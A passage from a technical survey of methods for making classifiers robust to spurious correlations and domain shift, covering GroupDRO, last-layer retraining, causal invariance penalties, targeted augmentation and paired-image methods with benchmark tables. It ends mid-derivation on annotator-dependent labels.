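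Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing did badly on MultiNLI because the shortcut there is mild. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation completely, but cutting the groups to equal size leaves only about 9,100 of the 206,175 pairs. GroupDRO keeps all the data and adjusts the group weights only as much as the losses require.

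The biggest change from the 2019 results is that standard training improved, from 63.7% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 79.7% on CelebA. GroupDRO's lead over it shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds, which is within the error, and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, which the 2019 comparison did not vary independently, and allowed 360 passes through Waterbirds.

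### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognize birds. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the standard way, then tested it on the same birds in front of plain gray. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original images to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on gray. So the network had learned the birds' features, but its last layer, which turns features into a prediction, gave too much weight to the background.

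Their method, deep feature reweighting, uses this in two stages. The developer first trains the whole network on all the data with standard training, then replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small set in which all groups are the same size, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The second stage is an ordinary logistic regression with one setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data, repeated the regression on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

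| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

These are worst-group accuracies. GroupDRO's figures on the first three datasets match those of Sagawa and colleagues. Retraining the last layer matched GroupDRO on three datasets and trailed it by three points on MultiNLI. Like GroupDRO, retraining lowered average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

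The comparison slightly favors last-layer retraining, because it trained on the validation images, which GroupDRO used only for tuning. This probably matters on Waterbirds, because the validation set has about 140 waterbirds on land, if the share of waterbirds is the same as in training, while the training set has 56. Kirichenko and colleagues report that reusing the training images for the last layer worked significantly worse. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) instead sets aside part of the training data for the last layer. Nguyen notes that GroupDRO can overfit small groups and reports that the split approach compares well with it, whether or not group labels are available in training.

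Retraining the last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit with images that show a handwritten 0 or 1 above an object that is harder to recognize. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network misclassified every test image in which it didn't. A retrained last layer could still identify the lower object well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognize than a 0 or 1.

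### What is left of GroupDRO's advantage

GroupDRO still clearly beats tuned standard training on CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, where it led by seven to ten points in the 2021 comparison. But GroupDRO uses group labels, so it should be compared with other methods that use them. Against training on balanced data or retraining the last layer, which use the same labels, it keeps its lead only on MultiNLI.

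Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, extended the comparison to 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, separates four ways in which the mix of groups can change:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute such as the background acts as a shortcut.
- In attribute imbalance, some values of an attribute are rare in training.
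- In class imbalance, some labels are rare in training.
- In attribute generalization, some values of an attribute are missing from training altogether.

Yang and colleagues find that current methods improve worst-group accuracy only for some of these shifts. Waterbirds combines the first three. By their measure, only four of the twelve datasets have a spurious correlation, so success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will succeed elsewhere. They classify MultiNLI, where GroupDRO did best against balancing, as having attribute imbalance but no spurious correlation, which fits the explanation that MultiNLI's shortcut is mild.

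They also warn that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For example, a classifier that was right on 90% of every group in CelebA would correctly label about 1,250 of the men in the training data as blond and wrongly label about 6,700 others as blond, so only 16% of the men it called blond would be. A developer who needs reliable positive predictions might prefer a model with lower worst-group accuracy.

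### Without group labels in training

Labelling the shortcut in every training example is expensive, so several methods try to infer the groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes training a first network briefly and treating the examples it gets wrong as the ones where the shortcut fails. A second network then trains on the same data, with those examples counted several times. On Waterbirds, the first network would mostly learn the background, so most of its mistakes would be birds on the wrong background.

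Kirichenko and colleagues list results for Just Train Twice of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, far above their own standard training. Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods equally and found that Just Train Twice was level with standard training on Waterbirds (85.6% against 85.5%), behind it on CelebA (75.6% against 79.7%), and clearly ahead only on CivilComments, by 6.5 points. Sampling the classes equally, which needs no inferred groups, did better on average than Just Train Twice (76.2% against 74.1%).

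Having group labels for a few examples is better than having none. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a first network on a small set of group labels, uses it to predict the group labels of the other examples, and then runs GroupDRO. The method scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA in the list by Kirichenko and colleagues, within about 2.5 points of GroupDRO with full group labels.

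GroupDRO also works to some extent with imprecise groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, giving 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training. But lipstick is a close substitute for gender, so the developer still needed a good idea of what the shortcut was.

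### Without group labels in validation

Idrissi and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training for every method they compared, including those that ignored group labels in training. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

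| Training method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Groups sampled equally | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Without group labels in the validation set, GroupDRO scored lower than standard training did with them. Those labels raised both methods' scores by about 15 points, while using labels in training raised GroupDRO's by seven or eight. Just Train Twice fell below standard training. Average accuracy rewards a model for following the shortcut, which is also the problem with training-domain selection on Colored MNIST.

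The composition of the validation set also matters. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in theirs and note that a typical validation set, split at random from the training data, would be just as skewed. On Waterbirds, a random set of 1,199 images would have about 14 waterbirds on land, so one more mistake would change the accuracy on that group by seven points. A developer with only such a set would choose settings largely by chance.

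Yang and colleagues find that selecting models by worst-class accuracy, which requires class labels but not group labels, works surprisingly well. One reason may be that a small group makes up a larger share of its class than of the whole dataset. In CelebA's training data, misclassifying every blond man lowers average accuracy by 0.9 points but accuracy on the blond class by 5.7 points.

### When a test group is missing from training

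GroupDRO can only weight groups that have training examples. Suppose the Waterbirds training set contained only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background would then get every training example right. Its worst-group training loss would be as low as that of a classifier that recognizes birds, so GroupDRO would not favor either one. The guarantee for every mixture of groups would cover only mixtures of those two groups.

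Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the standard way on such data, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, compared with 73.8% when 5% of the birds were on the wrong background. The first network still reached 94% on gray backgrounds, so it had learned the features of the birds. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, but that set would have to include the missing groups.

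### Whole domains as groups

DomainBed's training data have domain labels but no labels for the shortcut, so its version of GroupDRO treats each training domain as a group. This version did slightly worse than standard training. Under DomainBed's protocol, Xin and colleagues list averages of 70.1% for GroupDRO and 70.9% for standard training on the six datasets other than DomainNet. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists averages of 64.8% for GroupDRO and 66.6% for standard training with DomainNet included.

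| Dataset | Standard training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.4 ± 0.8 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 0.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.3 ± 0.2 |

The only large difference is on DomainNet, where GroupDRO lost 7.6 points. This is probably because some DomainNet domains, such as quick drawings, are harder than others, and GroupDRO keeps adding weight to a hard domain even if classifying it better doesn't improve accuracy on the rest.

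Colored MNIST shows why domains are poor substitutes for groups. When the reversed domain is held out, a classifier that uses color is right 80% of the time on its worst training domain, while one that uses shape is right only 75%. GroupDRO therefore learns to use color, as standard training does, and did no better than standard training on the reversed domain. If the groups were the four combinations of label and color, the color classifier would be wrong on every green image with label 1. The shape classifier would still be right 75% of the time in every group, so GroupDRO would learn to use shape.

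The test domain also lies outside the mixtures that GroupDRO protects against. No mixture of the 80% and 90% domains has color matching the label 10% of the time, and no mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons produces sketches. Training on the worst of several domains can still help with a new domain if it comes from the same source as the training domains and there are enough of them. Dwork and colleagues prove that if some classifier does well on every domain, the share of new domains where the worst-case choice has too high an error is, up to a constant factor, at most

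$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of training domains, and $d$ measures how many domains the available classifiers can do well or badly on in every combination. With three training domains, $d=1$ and 95% confidence, the expression is about 1.4, so unless the constant is small the guarantee is empty.

DomainBed also scores methods by their average over test domains, whereas GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst training group. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) points out that DomainBed's five datasets of photographs and drawings have only four or six domains each, too few to compare methods meaningfully on the worst domains.

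## Known causes of the shift: matched constraints and targeted augmentation

GroupDRO requires information about which training examples contain the shortcut, but not about how the shortcut became linked to the label. Developers often know this too. For example, hospitals stain tissue differently, wildlife cameras stay in one place, and the backgrounds in Waterbirds were chosen to match the birds. Some methods use this knowledge to choose an invariance penalty that fits the cause of the shift. Others change the training images so that the shortcut varies at random. Both approaches have beaten standard training by wide margins, although the baseline was sometimes weak.

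### How the shortcut got its link to the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied text classifiers that change their prediction when someone alters an irrelevant part of the text. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to an attribute $A$ if

$$f(X(a))=f(X(a'))\quad\text{for all values } a,a',$$

where $X(a)$ is the input as it would have been if the attribute had the value $a$ and nothing else had changed. Ordinary data cannot confirm this, because each review exists in only one version. But an invariant predictor also has to satisfy an independence condition that ordinary data can test, and the right condition depends on how the attribute became linked to the label. There are three main possibilities, the same ones that Grunenwald and colleagues used to build text shortcuts for their tests of IRM:

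- The label causes the attribute. In Colored MNIST, for example, the label determines the color.
- The label and the attribute have a common cause. Book buyers may write more positive reviews than clothing buyers and also vote "helpful" more often, which links sentiment to helpfulness.
- The dataset includes only certain combinations of label and attribute. If only excellent horror films attract 100 reviews but most romantic comedies do, a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews links genre to rating.

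The causal direction between content and label also matters. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the content causes the label. When a reviewer settles on two stars and then writes a text to explain the rating, the label causes the content.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) derives a condition for each combination. "Overall" means that the model's outputs have the same distribution for every value of the attribute ($f(X)\perp A$). "Within each label" means that this holds among examples with the same label ($f(X)\perp A\mid Y$).

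| Link between attribute and label | Content causes the label | Label causes the content |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes the attribute | within each label | within each label |
| Common cause | overall | within each label |
| Selection | within each label | within each label |
| No link | both | both |

Colored MNIST shows why the overall condition is wrong when the label causes the attribute. In the domain where color matches the label 90% of the time, a perfect shape rule predicts label 1 for $0.9\times 0.75+0.1\times 0.25=70\%$ of red images and 30% of green ones, so the overall condition would penalize it. A classifier that meets the overall condition by predicting label 1 equally often for both colors can be right on at most about 56% of the images in that domain. Among images with label 1, however, the shape rule predicts 1 for 75% of both red and green images, so it satisfies the condition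 within each label.

With a common cause, the condition within each label can be the wrong one. Suppose that book reviews are always positive and clothing reviews always negative, and that half of each are detailed. Book buyers find every review helpful, while clothing buyers find only detailed ones helpful. A model that predicts helpfulness from detail alone gives positive and negative reviews the same average prediction. But among the helpful reviews, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are detailed, so a penalty within each label would discourage the model from using detail, the feature it should rely on.

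### The penalties

Both papers enforce the conditions with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that training can estimate from samples. For outputs $u,u'$ drawn from distribution $P$ and $v,v'$ from distribution $Q$, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v),$$

where $k$ is a similarity score that is high when two outputs are close. The distance is zero if outputs are as similar across the two distributions as within them. With two labels and two attribute values, and $P_{a}$ and $P_{a,y}$ for the distributions of the model's outputs at attribute value $a$ and label $y$, the penalties are

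$$\text{overall: }\ \mathrm{MMD}(P_{0},P_{1}),\qquad\text{within each label: }\ \mathrm{MMD}(P_{0,0},P_{1,0})+\mathrm{MMD}(P_{0,1},P_{1,1}).$$

Training minimizes the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times one of the penalties. These penalties use the same distance as the MMD method in DomainBed, but apply it across values of the attribute instead of across domains. They need the attribute, or a stand-in for it, for every training example, but can work with a single training domain.

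Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on the language model BERT. In one experiment on Amazon clothing reviews, they attached a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" in a random half of the reviews, and selected reviews so that the suffix was linked to the score. Because the score causes the text, the penalty within each label is the right one. It made predictions less sensitive to the suffix, so that switching the suffix changed 1.4% of them, compared with 2.8% in the best result with the overall penalty.

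In another experiment, they linked a review's sentiment to its helpfulness or its product category and varied the link at test time. For helpfulness, standard training did worse than guessing once the link was strongly reversed, and the overall penalty held up best. For product category, which causes the text, the penalty within each label did best, and the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

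Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee invariance, because the condition concerns distributions, not individual examples. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the part of the text unaffected by the attribute is statistically independent of the attribute. If the two share a cause, such as topic, the penalty removes more information than necessary.

### Several attributes that shift at once

Kaur and colleagues combined shifts that require different conditions. Their combined MNIST dataset links color to the label, as in Colored MNIST, and rotates the digits by 15 and 60 degrees in the training domains and 90 degrees in the test domain. Small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories, has a lighting condition that goes with the category in 90% and 95% of the images in the training domains but is unrelated to it in the test domain. The camera angle also changes between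 domains. In their version of Waterbirds, half of the training images are darkened and every test image shows rain.

Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), requires the developer to specify how each attribute is linked to the label, then looks up the matching condition and adds one penalty per attribute. The table compares CACM with standard training and the best of 14 other methods. The figures are test-domain accuracies (worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds) with standard errors.

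| Dataset and shift | Standard training | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, color | 30.9 ± 1.6 | 50.0 ± 0.1 (IRM) | 70.4 ± 0.5 |
| MNIST, rotation | 61.9 ± 0.5 | 62.5 ± 0.7 (CORAL) | 62.4 ± 0.4 |
| MNIST, both | 25.2 ± 1.3 | 49.3 ± 0.3 (IB-IRM) | 54.1 ± 1.3 |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 ± 0.7 | 66.7 ± 1.5 (IRM) | 85.4 ± 0.5 |
| Toys, camera angle | 78.6 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 0.5 (Mixup) | 80.5 ± 0.6 |
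| Toys, both | 64.0 ± 1.2 | 64.2 ± 0.6 (MLDG) | 69.6 ± 1.6 |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0 ± 3.7 | 78.5 ± 1.8 (DANN) | 84.5 ± 0.6 |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0 ± 1.1 | 64.7 ± 2.4 (Mixup) | 70.5 ± 1.1 |

CACM gained 20 to 40 points of accuracy over standard training on shifts in color and lighting, which the label determines. It gained at most two points on shifts in rotation and camera angle, which are unrelated to the label. When color and rotation both shifted in the digit images, CACM was the only method to beat random guessing, by four points.

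On the digits and toys, CACM also received the color or lighting of each training image, while the other methods received only the domain. On a separate artificial dataset, Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods the attribute too, by treating each of its values as a domain. The best of them reached 75.0%, against 89.3% for CACM, so the extra information didn't explain all of CACM's lead there.

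The Waterbirds result is weaker than it looks. GroupDRO, with the same group labels, scored 70.4% in this comparison but 87.1% when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it. With their tuning, even standard training did about as well as CACM. All scores in the table also rely on validation data that follow the test distribution, which amounts to oracle selection for the digits and toys.

Kaur and colleagues prove that no method with a single fixed condition can have equal loss across domains for every kind of link. This helps explain why DomainBed's methods, most of which use one fixed penalty, win on some datasets and lose on others. However, the condition within each label is valid in every row of the table of conditions except the one for a common cause where the content causes the label. A developer who can rule out that case can use this condition without distinguishing the others.

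### The wrong penalty

Kaur and colleagues tried four penalties on the toys with the lighting shift. The comparison should be within each label because the label determines the lighting, and within each domain because the domains contain different toys, which links shape to domain.

| Outputs must match across lighting conditions | Test-domain accuracy |
|---|---|
| no penalty (standard training) | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
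| overall | 72.7 ± 1.1 |
| within each domain | 76.2 ± 0.9 |
| within each label | 79.7 ± 0.9 |
| within each label and domain | 85.4 ± 0.5 |

Every penalty beat standard training here, even the wrong ones. But the validation data came from the test distribution, which allowed the researchers to pick a harmless penalty weight. When they raised the weight from 1 to 100, accuracy fell below 40% with the penalty applied within each domain, but stayed about the same with the correct penalty. A developer without such validation data could easily choose a weight at which a wrong penalty does worse than standard training.

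Swapping the roles of lighting and camera angle also removed most of the gain. On the toys with both shifts, the swap lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%, which was about one percentage point above standard training.

### Targeted augmentation

A penalty can only discourage a network from using a shortcut. If the developer can edit the shortcut in the data, standard training on the edited data may be enough. Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the examples, but the usual alterations, such as flips and crops, leave most shortcuts in place. Altering everything that differs between domains can remove useful information.

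In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) split input features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label everywhere. A targeted augmentation randomizes only the features that vary between domains and carry no label information. Their three datasets are iWildCam (photographs from 243 training wildlife cameras), Camelyon17 (tissue slides from three training hospitals) and BirdCalls (recordings from nine training microphones).

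| Dataset | Varies, no label information | Varies, predicts the label | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | details of the background, such as the number of trees | habitat | paste the animal onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded its species |
| Camelyon17 | color of the stain | tissue features linked to cancer stage | randomly shift the two stain colors |
| BirdCalls | microphone noise and volume | background sounds of the habitat | paste the call onto recordings from the same region and vary the volume |

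Habitat helps identify the animals in the photographs, which are often blurred or partly hidden. Elephants don't live wild in Guatemala, so a Guatemalan forest in the background rules them out even if the animal is hard to see.

The researchers explain the benefit with a linear model that has unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. Its inputs include $p$ features that vary between domains, of which $p_r$ help to predict the label. With few domains, the useless features identify the domain, and a model can memorize which label values go with each one. Let $C$ be the extra error of a model that ignores all $p$ features. The expected extra error on a new domain is then

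$$\text{no augmentation: at least } C\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big),\qquad\text{randomize all: exactly } C,$$

$$\text{targeted: at most } C\Big(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2(p_r+2)\log(4Dp_r)}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\Big).$$

Here $\gamma^2$ is the variance of a feature between domains divided by its variance within them, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can be larger when there are more domains. The paper's simulations use $\gamma^2=10$, with 5 useful and 500 useless features. For these values and 200 domains, the error is at least 60% of $C$ without augmentation and below about 7% with targeted augmentation (at $r=0.2$). Flips and crops don't improve on the lower bound, because they add examples but no new domains. The upper bound applies only when there are many domains, so it doesn't cover the three hospitals of Camelyon17.

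Gao and colleagues compared targeted augmentation with generic augmentations such as RandAugment, which applies random image edits, and with CORAL, IRM and other methods that aim for invariance. The table gives test-domain macro F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over classes) for the animals and birds, and test-domain accuracy for the tumors. The standard training result on tumors comes from Sener and Koltun's runs, so that comparison is only approximate.

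| Method | iWildCam | BirdCalls | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 27.8 ± 1.2 | about 70 |
| Best competing method | 33.3 | 31.8 | 75.3 |
| Pasting onto any background or region | 34.7 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 1.0 | not applicable |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 1.0 | 90.5 |

Preserving the habitat when randomizing backgrounds raised scores by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls, nearly three standard errors in both cases. Most of the total gain came from the randomization itself, and even the version that ignored habitat beat every competing method. RandAugment did well on the animal and tumor images, but Mixup and CutMix lowered some scores, perhaps because blending two tissue images distorts the cells.

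Targeted augmentation also raised in-distribution scores, from 46.5 to 50.2 on iWildCam and from 70.0 to 75.6 on BirdCalls. Training-domain selection would therefore favor targeted augmentation over standard training, but it rejects a strong IRM penalty on Colored MNIST.

Targeted augmentation gave smaller gains with CLIP, a stronger pretrained model. It raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. On Camelyon17, CLIP without the augmentation was more accurate than the smaller network with it.

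### Pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut

A developer who cannot describe the shortcut may still be able to provide examples of it, such as photographs of the same bird in front of land and water. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove that such pairs are in principle enough for a model to generalize to new domains. If a model gives the same prediction for any two images with the same essential content and has the lowest possible training loss, it is optimal on every new domain whose content appeared in training. The proof assumes that the label depends only on that content, which is untrue of camera-trap images to the extent that habitat helps identify the animal.

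Real pairs are few and imperfect. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, present a method that uses them in four steps:

1. Run both images of each pair through a frozen pretrained network and subtract one feature vector from the other, giving a difference $\delta_j$ for pair $j$.
2. Average over the $k$ pairs to get the matrix $\Sigma=\frac{1}{k}\sum_j\delta_j\delta_j^\top$. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the pairs differ most.
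3. Remove the $r$ leading directions from the features of every training and test image.
4. Train a linear classifier on what remains, with standard training or any other objective.

The usual alternative is a consistency penalty, which adds $\lambda\,w^\top\Sigma w$ to the loss and so penalizes any weight vector $w$ that gives paired images different scores. Suppose the pairs have an average squared difference of 4 on the first feature, because of the background, and 1 on the second, because of noise. The penalty is then $\lambda(4w_1^2+w_2^2)$, so it also shrinks the weight on the second feature, even though that feature may be useful. GRIT with $r=1$ removes the first feature and leaves the second unchanged.

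Bai and colleagues tested both approaches on frozen CLIP features. They made 256 pairs for Colored MNIST, each showing one digit in both colors, and 240 pairs for Waterbirds, each showing one bird on land and on water. The table gives accuracy on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over ten runs.

| Objective | Colored MNIST: no pairs | Consistency penalty | GRIT | Waterbirds: no pairs | Consistency penalty | GRIT |
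|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 17.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| IRM | 59.9 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| GroupDRO | 30.9 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 81.9 |

GRIT improved all eight objectives tested on both datasets. On Colored MNIST, the objectives scored between 17.0% and 65.3% without pairs and between 67.6% and 70.3% with GRIT, so the choice of objective hardly mattered once the color direction was removed. On Waterbirds, standard training with GRIT still did worse than GroupDRO without pairs, which suggests that group labels for the whole training set helped more than 240 pairs. Both approaches also needed validation data with group labels or held-out color domains.

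The pairs have to cover every shortcut. In UrbanCars, both the background and an object next to the car are linked to the car's class in training. Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs in standard training and varied how many changed the background and how many changed the object.

| Pairs used by GRIT | Background misleads | Object misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
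| 256 background | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| 128 of each | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 |
| 256 object | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 |

With background pairs alone, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4% on images where the object was misleading, probably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background. A developer who knew only about the background would therefore have made the model worse on those images. With object pairs alone, accuracy on images where the background was misleading rose from 45.4% to 53.9%.

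Bai and colleagues prove that GRIT's error from misjudging the shortcut directions shrinks roughly with $1/\sqrt{k}$ once there are more pairs than features, and grows with the noise in the pairs relative to the weakest real shortcut. Their experiments used about half as many pairs as CLIP has features (512), so the guarantee does not cover their good results. In a separate test with artificial features and two color shortcuts, the consistency penalty was competitive with GRIT when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs GRIT reached 80.0% and the penalty reached 71.4%. Setting $r$ too small leaves some shortcut directions in place, and setting it too large may remove useful information.

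### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can produce such variants without new photographs. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one program to find the object named by the label and another to trace its outline. A diffusion model then generates four new backgrounds per training image from prompts such as "lake" or "forest", leaving the object unchanged.

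Before learning the labels, the network learns to give variants of the same object similar features and different objects dissimilar ones. The researchers then train it on the labels for six passes through the data. They weight all groups equally for the first two passes and use GroupDRO for the other four. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over three runs. MetaShift and NICO++ are collections of photographs that show objects in different contexts.

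| Method | Group labels used in | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | neither | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| Last layer retrained | validation | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Generated backgrounds | training and validation | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

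Yadav and colleagues emphasize a gain of 21.7 points over standard training on Waterbirds, but that baseline had no group labels for either training or tuning. The gain over retraining the last layer is 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 on NICO++, both well within the error. The improvement is clear only on MetaShift, where it is 8.9 points. The best competing method on that dataset, which recombines parts of existing images, reached 78.3%.

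The generated images also didn't help by themselves. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO trained directly on the variants scored 89.6%, about two points below the GroupDRO score in the table. The step that aligns the variants' features was needed to reach 92.5%.

Errors in the outlines seem to do limited harm. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a related method for making a pretrained model's features ignore the background. The method still worked well when the outlines included some background or cut off parts of the object, and even plain boxes around the object gave notable gains. Its worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks was 30 points higher than with CLIP's original features. But the method does not suit shortcuts that are part of the object, such as gender in the CelebA portraits, where there is no background to replace.

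### Finding out the cause

The methods differ in what a developer has to know and how the developer can check it.

| Method | Required knowledge | Ways to check | Possible cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched penalty | the attribute of each training example and its link to the label | records of how the data were collected, statistical tests in simple cases | accuracy below 40% on the toys with a strong wrong penalty |
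| Targeted augmentation | which differences between domains carry label information | advice from ecologists or pathologists, tests on held-out domains | 4.1 points on BirdCalls when calls moved between regions |
| Paired images | pairs that vary every shortcut and keep the content | accuracy on images where each suspected shortcut misleads | 7.6 points on UrbanCars when the object misled |
| Generated backgrounds | that the shortcut is in the background | accuracy with the background replaced by plain gray | little or no gain if the shortcut is part of the object |

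Data can identify the cause only in simple cases. A standard test shows whether an attribute is linked to the label. If it is, Kaur and colleagues give two further checks, which are valid if the developer has recorded every attribute, all the attributes have the same kind of link to the label, and the content has the same distribution in every domain. If the label is independent of the domain once the attribute is known, the cause is selection. Otherwise, the label causes the attribute if the input is independent of the domain once both attribute and label are known, and the two share a common cause if it is not. In Colored MNIST, 80% of red images have label 1 in one training domain and 90% in the other, which rules out selection. Images with the same color and label have the same distribution in both domains, so the checks correctly identify the label as the cause of the color. When the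 content also varies between domains, the data cannot distinguish the three causes, and the developer has to know how the data were generated.

Kaur and colleagues treat the hospital in Camelyon17 as unrelated to the tumor label, which would make matching features across hospitals a valid constraint. But Gao and colleagues point out that nearly half of the patients in one training hospital had later-stage cancer, while most patients in the other two had earlier-stage cancer. If that difference shows in the tissue, matching features across hospitals removes information about tumors. This may be one reason why CORAL scored about 11 points below standard training on this dataset in Sener and Koltun's results.

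## Labels that depend on the annotator: giving the model a description of the domain

Matched penalties, targeted augmentation and paired images all train a model to ignore what differs between domains, which is the wrong aim when the correct label depends on the domain. In a sentiment dataset about aging, five people rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life" on a five-point scale. Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A model given only the sentence must predict the same label for all five, so it can be right for at most two.

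Researchers call this posterior drift, because the posterior, the probability of each label given the input, differs between domains. Here, each annotator (a person who supplies labels) is a domain. Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* that developers can beat standard training under posterior drift without a new training objective. Their method, domain-informed ERM, is standard training with a description of the domain added to each input, both during training and afterwards. It raised accuracy on the sentiment data from 49.1% to 90.5%, although the model had almost certainly seen labels from the test annotators in training. On Amazon reviews by people whose reviews were not in the training data, accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

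### How much a description can help

Let $f_{\text{pool}}(x)$ be the best possible rule that sees only the input $x$, and $f_{\text{DI}}(x,m)$ the best possible rule that also sees a description $m$ of the domain. Each picks the most probable label given what it sees. Their error rates are $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{DI}}$. The informed rule can't be worse, because it could always ignore the description. How much better it is depends on the margin

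$$\gamma(x,m)=P(\text{most likely label}\mid x,m)-P(\text{second most likely label}\mid x,m).$$

Where the two rules give the same label, the description makes no difference. Where they differ, the informed rule picks the most likely label and the pooled rule picks the second most likely at best, so the pooled rule is right less often by at least the margin. Averaging over inputs and descriptions gives

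$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}(X)\ne f_{\text{DI}}(X,M)\}\big]\ \le\ R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\ \le\ \Pr\{f_{\text{pool}}(X)\ne f_{\text{DI}}(X,M)\}.$$

Zhu and colleagues also derive a simpler bound that doesn't involve the pooled rule. Suppose the margin is always at least $\gamma$. Suppose also that if one draws two descriptions independently for the same input, the informed rule gives them different labels with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then

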